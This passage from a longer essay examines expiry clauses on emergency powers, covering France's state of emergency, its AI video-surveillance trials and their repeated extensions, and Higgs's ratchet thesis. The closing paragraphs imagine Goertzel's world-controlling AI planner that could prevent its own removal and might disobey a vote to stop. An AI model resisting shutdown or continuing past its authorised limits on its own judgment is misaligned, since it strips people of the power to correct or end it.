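Ackerman expected that no modern legislature would keep producing 80 per cent majorities unless terrorists struck repeatedly with devastating effect. They did so in France. The National Assembly approved the first extension of the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6. In July 2016, days after a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, it approved another by 489 to 26. Requiring such majorities therefore fails as a safeguard after repeated attacks, when people are most afraid.

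Just before the state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, parliament put milder versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary counter-terrorism law. The police now needed a judge's permission to search a home, and the minister could no longer confine a suspect to his house, only to an area at least as large as his town. These provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and in 2021 made them permanent. They still matter to French policing, and an Assemblée nationale report on security at the 2024 Olympics covers both home searches and individual surveillance orders.

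This is entrenchment, though on milder terms than the emergency. It also gave the government a precedent. In 2026 ministers proposed letting the police search homes for weapons anywhere in the country on suspicion, with a judge's permission, even if the occupants had committed no offence. They argued that similar searches had worked during the state of emergency. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on its bills, replied that this counted against the proposal, because the searches had no justification without comparable circumstances. It told the government to remove them from the bill.

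### An experiment that keeps being extended

France also provides the closest real test of an expiry clause on intrusive AI control. In May 2023 it authorised software that watches live camera footage for events such as a crowd surge, an abandoned bag or someone entering a closed area, and alerts a human operator. According to the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the national railway has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, which helps explain the software's appeal. The law did not allow facial recognition, limited the software to large sporting, recreational and cultural events, and authorised it only as an experiment ending on 31 March 2025.

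The case arose from the Paris Olympics rather than an attack, so it provides little evidence about public fear, but it does show what can happen to an expiry date.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The constitutional court upholds the experiment, with reservations |
| January 2025 | The evaluation committee reports mixed results |
| March 2025 | The authorisation expires |
| April 2025 | The court strikes down an extension because parliament had attached it to an unrelated bill |
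| February 2026 | Parliament revives the experiment until the end of 2027 |
| Summer 2026 | A new law extends it to 2030 and to more places |

The Conseil constitutionnel gave its first ruling in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), and the Conseil d'État traces most of the later steps. The clause caused the authorisation to lapse for more than ten months, but the experiment then came back, and each extension ended later than the last.

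An independent committee reviewed the software and found that it performed fairly well at detecting intrusions and crowd density, unevenly with abandoned objects and guns, and very poorly with fires and people who had fallen. The software had led to few interventions. The committee thought that the experiment, as run, did not infringe civil liberties. It said that whether to abandon, extend or keep the system was a political choice outside its remit.

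The Sénat, the upper house, then concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. Its report, subtitled "Après les JOP, jouons les prolongations" (roughly "After the Games, let's play extra time"), leaned towards an extension. The same reasoning could justify extensions for ever, because anyone can ask for more time after an inconclusive trial, and most trials will be inconclusive if nobody has said in advance what would count as failure. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale's law committee supported the extension to the end of 2027 while insisting that an experiment is not meant to go on for ever. Parliament extended the trial again within months of adopting that date.

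The 2026 law also changes what the software is for. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the police can now use it around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, which the interior minister will list by decree. An authorisation, which used to last a few weeks, can now last three months, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, expects authorisations to become almost permanent in practice, and notes that the authorities had already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts.

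The Conseil d'État is less worried. It thinks a longer trial will allow a better evaluation, and stresses that facial recognition remains excluded and that the minister must justify each place on the list. The Assemblée nationale voted to widen the system with a similar experiment against theft in shops, but negotiators from the two houses kept such a provision out of the 2026 law. Still, Félix Tréguer, a campaigner quoted in TechRadar's *The 2024 Paris Olympics are gone*, called the trials a first step towards legalising the technology, and so far he has been more accurate than those who promised an end date.

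### Does power ratchet upwards?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew in bursts during wars and depressions, and that it shrank after each one, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. In a crisis, people demand that the government do something. Officials prefer methods that hide the cost, such as conscripting soldiers instead of paying enough to attract volunteers. By the time the crisis ends, new agencies have staff and clients who want them to continue, courts have approved the new powers, and the public has got used to them. When the next crisis comes, the government expands from this larger size.

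Governments also give powers back. In 2006, after the London bombings, Britain's parliament raised the limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge to 28 days, subject to regular renewal. A new government let the measure lapse in January 2011, and the limit returned to 14 days. It also scrapped its predecessor's identity card scheme and destroyed the database. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired on schedule in 2022. In the United States, Congress took until 1971 to repeal a 1950 law that allowed the detention of suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency.

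Government also grows without crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and ended the twentieth century with a larger state than most of the countries that fought in them. This supports Posner and Vermeule's view that emergencies don't reliably ratchet power upwards, and people who believe in the ratchet may be remembering only the powers that survived. But the examples refute only the claim that governments never give power back. For some kinds of measure, r could still be well above one third.

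Surveillance may well be one of them. A lockdown annoys almost everybody every day, so voters want it to end. Most people never notice software that watches a camera feed, and the French committee was struck by how few comments it received from the public. The cameras are already there, switching the software on at another station costs little, and the people it wrongly flags are few and scattered. Besides a date in the law, the successful reversals in Britain needed a new government that had campaigned for civil liberties, and the American lapse of 2020 needed a deadlock.

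These cases are too few and too varied to give an estimate of r, but they suggest which expiry clauses are weak. A clause is likely to fail if a simple majority can renew it without much debate, if ministers can extend the system to new places by decree, or if nobody has to delete the data and dismantle the equipment when the system ends. It is stronger if the law states beforehand what results would count as failure and gives an independent body the power to stop the system.

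### What an AI should do with the rule

An AI adviser can apply these points without telling anyone that fear is distorting their judgment. If the minister asks it to draft the scanning law a month after the attack, it could offer a version that covers only named suspects and requires a second vote after three months, then a larger majority for each later renewal. It should tell her that governments often extend surveillance powers past their end dates, so a promise that the law is temporary may not hold. If delay would be disastrous, it should say that too. Its advice would be most useful before any attack, when the country can agree on an emergency procedure calmly rather than having to invent one in a panic.

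An operator can help enforce an expiry clause. Engineers could design the scanning system to stop on the set date unless it receives a new authorisation signed by several independent bodies. Officials would then have to act to keep scanning, just as Congress would have had to act to keep Section 215. The operator should publish its false alarms in time for each vote. It should not decide for itself that the emergency is over, or continue past the deadline because it calculates that the danger remains. Legislators would also need to specify what happens to investigations already under way, since the American powers survived for those.

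Goertzel's planner is a harder case. It would control the whole world's surveillance and a large force of robots, so it could prevent its own removal. Nobody could be confident that an expiry clause would work, and L would be enormous. Suppose L is 10,000 and there is only a 1 per cent chance that people would regret switching the planner on. The expected loss from acting is 100. The expected loss from waiting is 99 even if D is 100, the value at which acting immediately was better for the scanning law, so waiting is slightly better here. A large enough disaster, such as Bostrom's easy nukes, would change that result, but an ordinary terrorist attack would not.

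If people built a planner anyway, they could at least require it to win votes to keep acting. Goertzel's nanny may do whatever a strong majority does not oppose. Under Ackerman's schedule, it would need 60 per cent support to continue after about three months and 80 per cent after about seven, so in the invented country it would have had to stop scanning at the first renewal. This protects people only if the planner obeys a vote to stop even when it predicts that more people will die as a result, and they would have to be sure it would obey before they gave it the robots.
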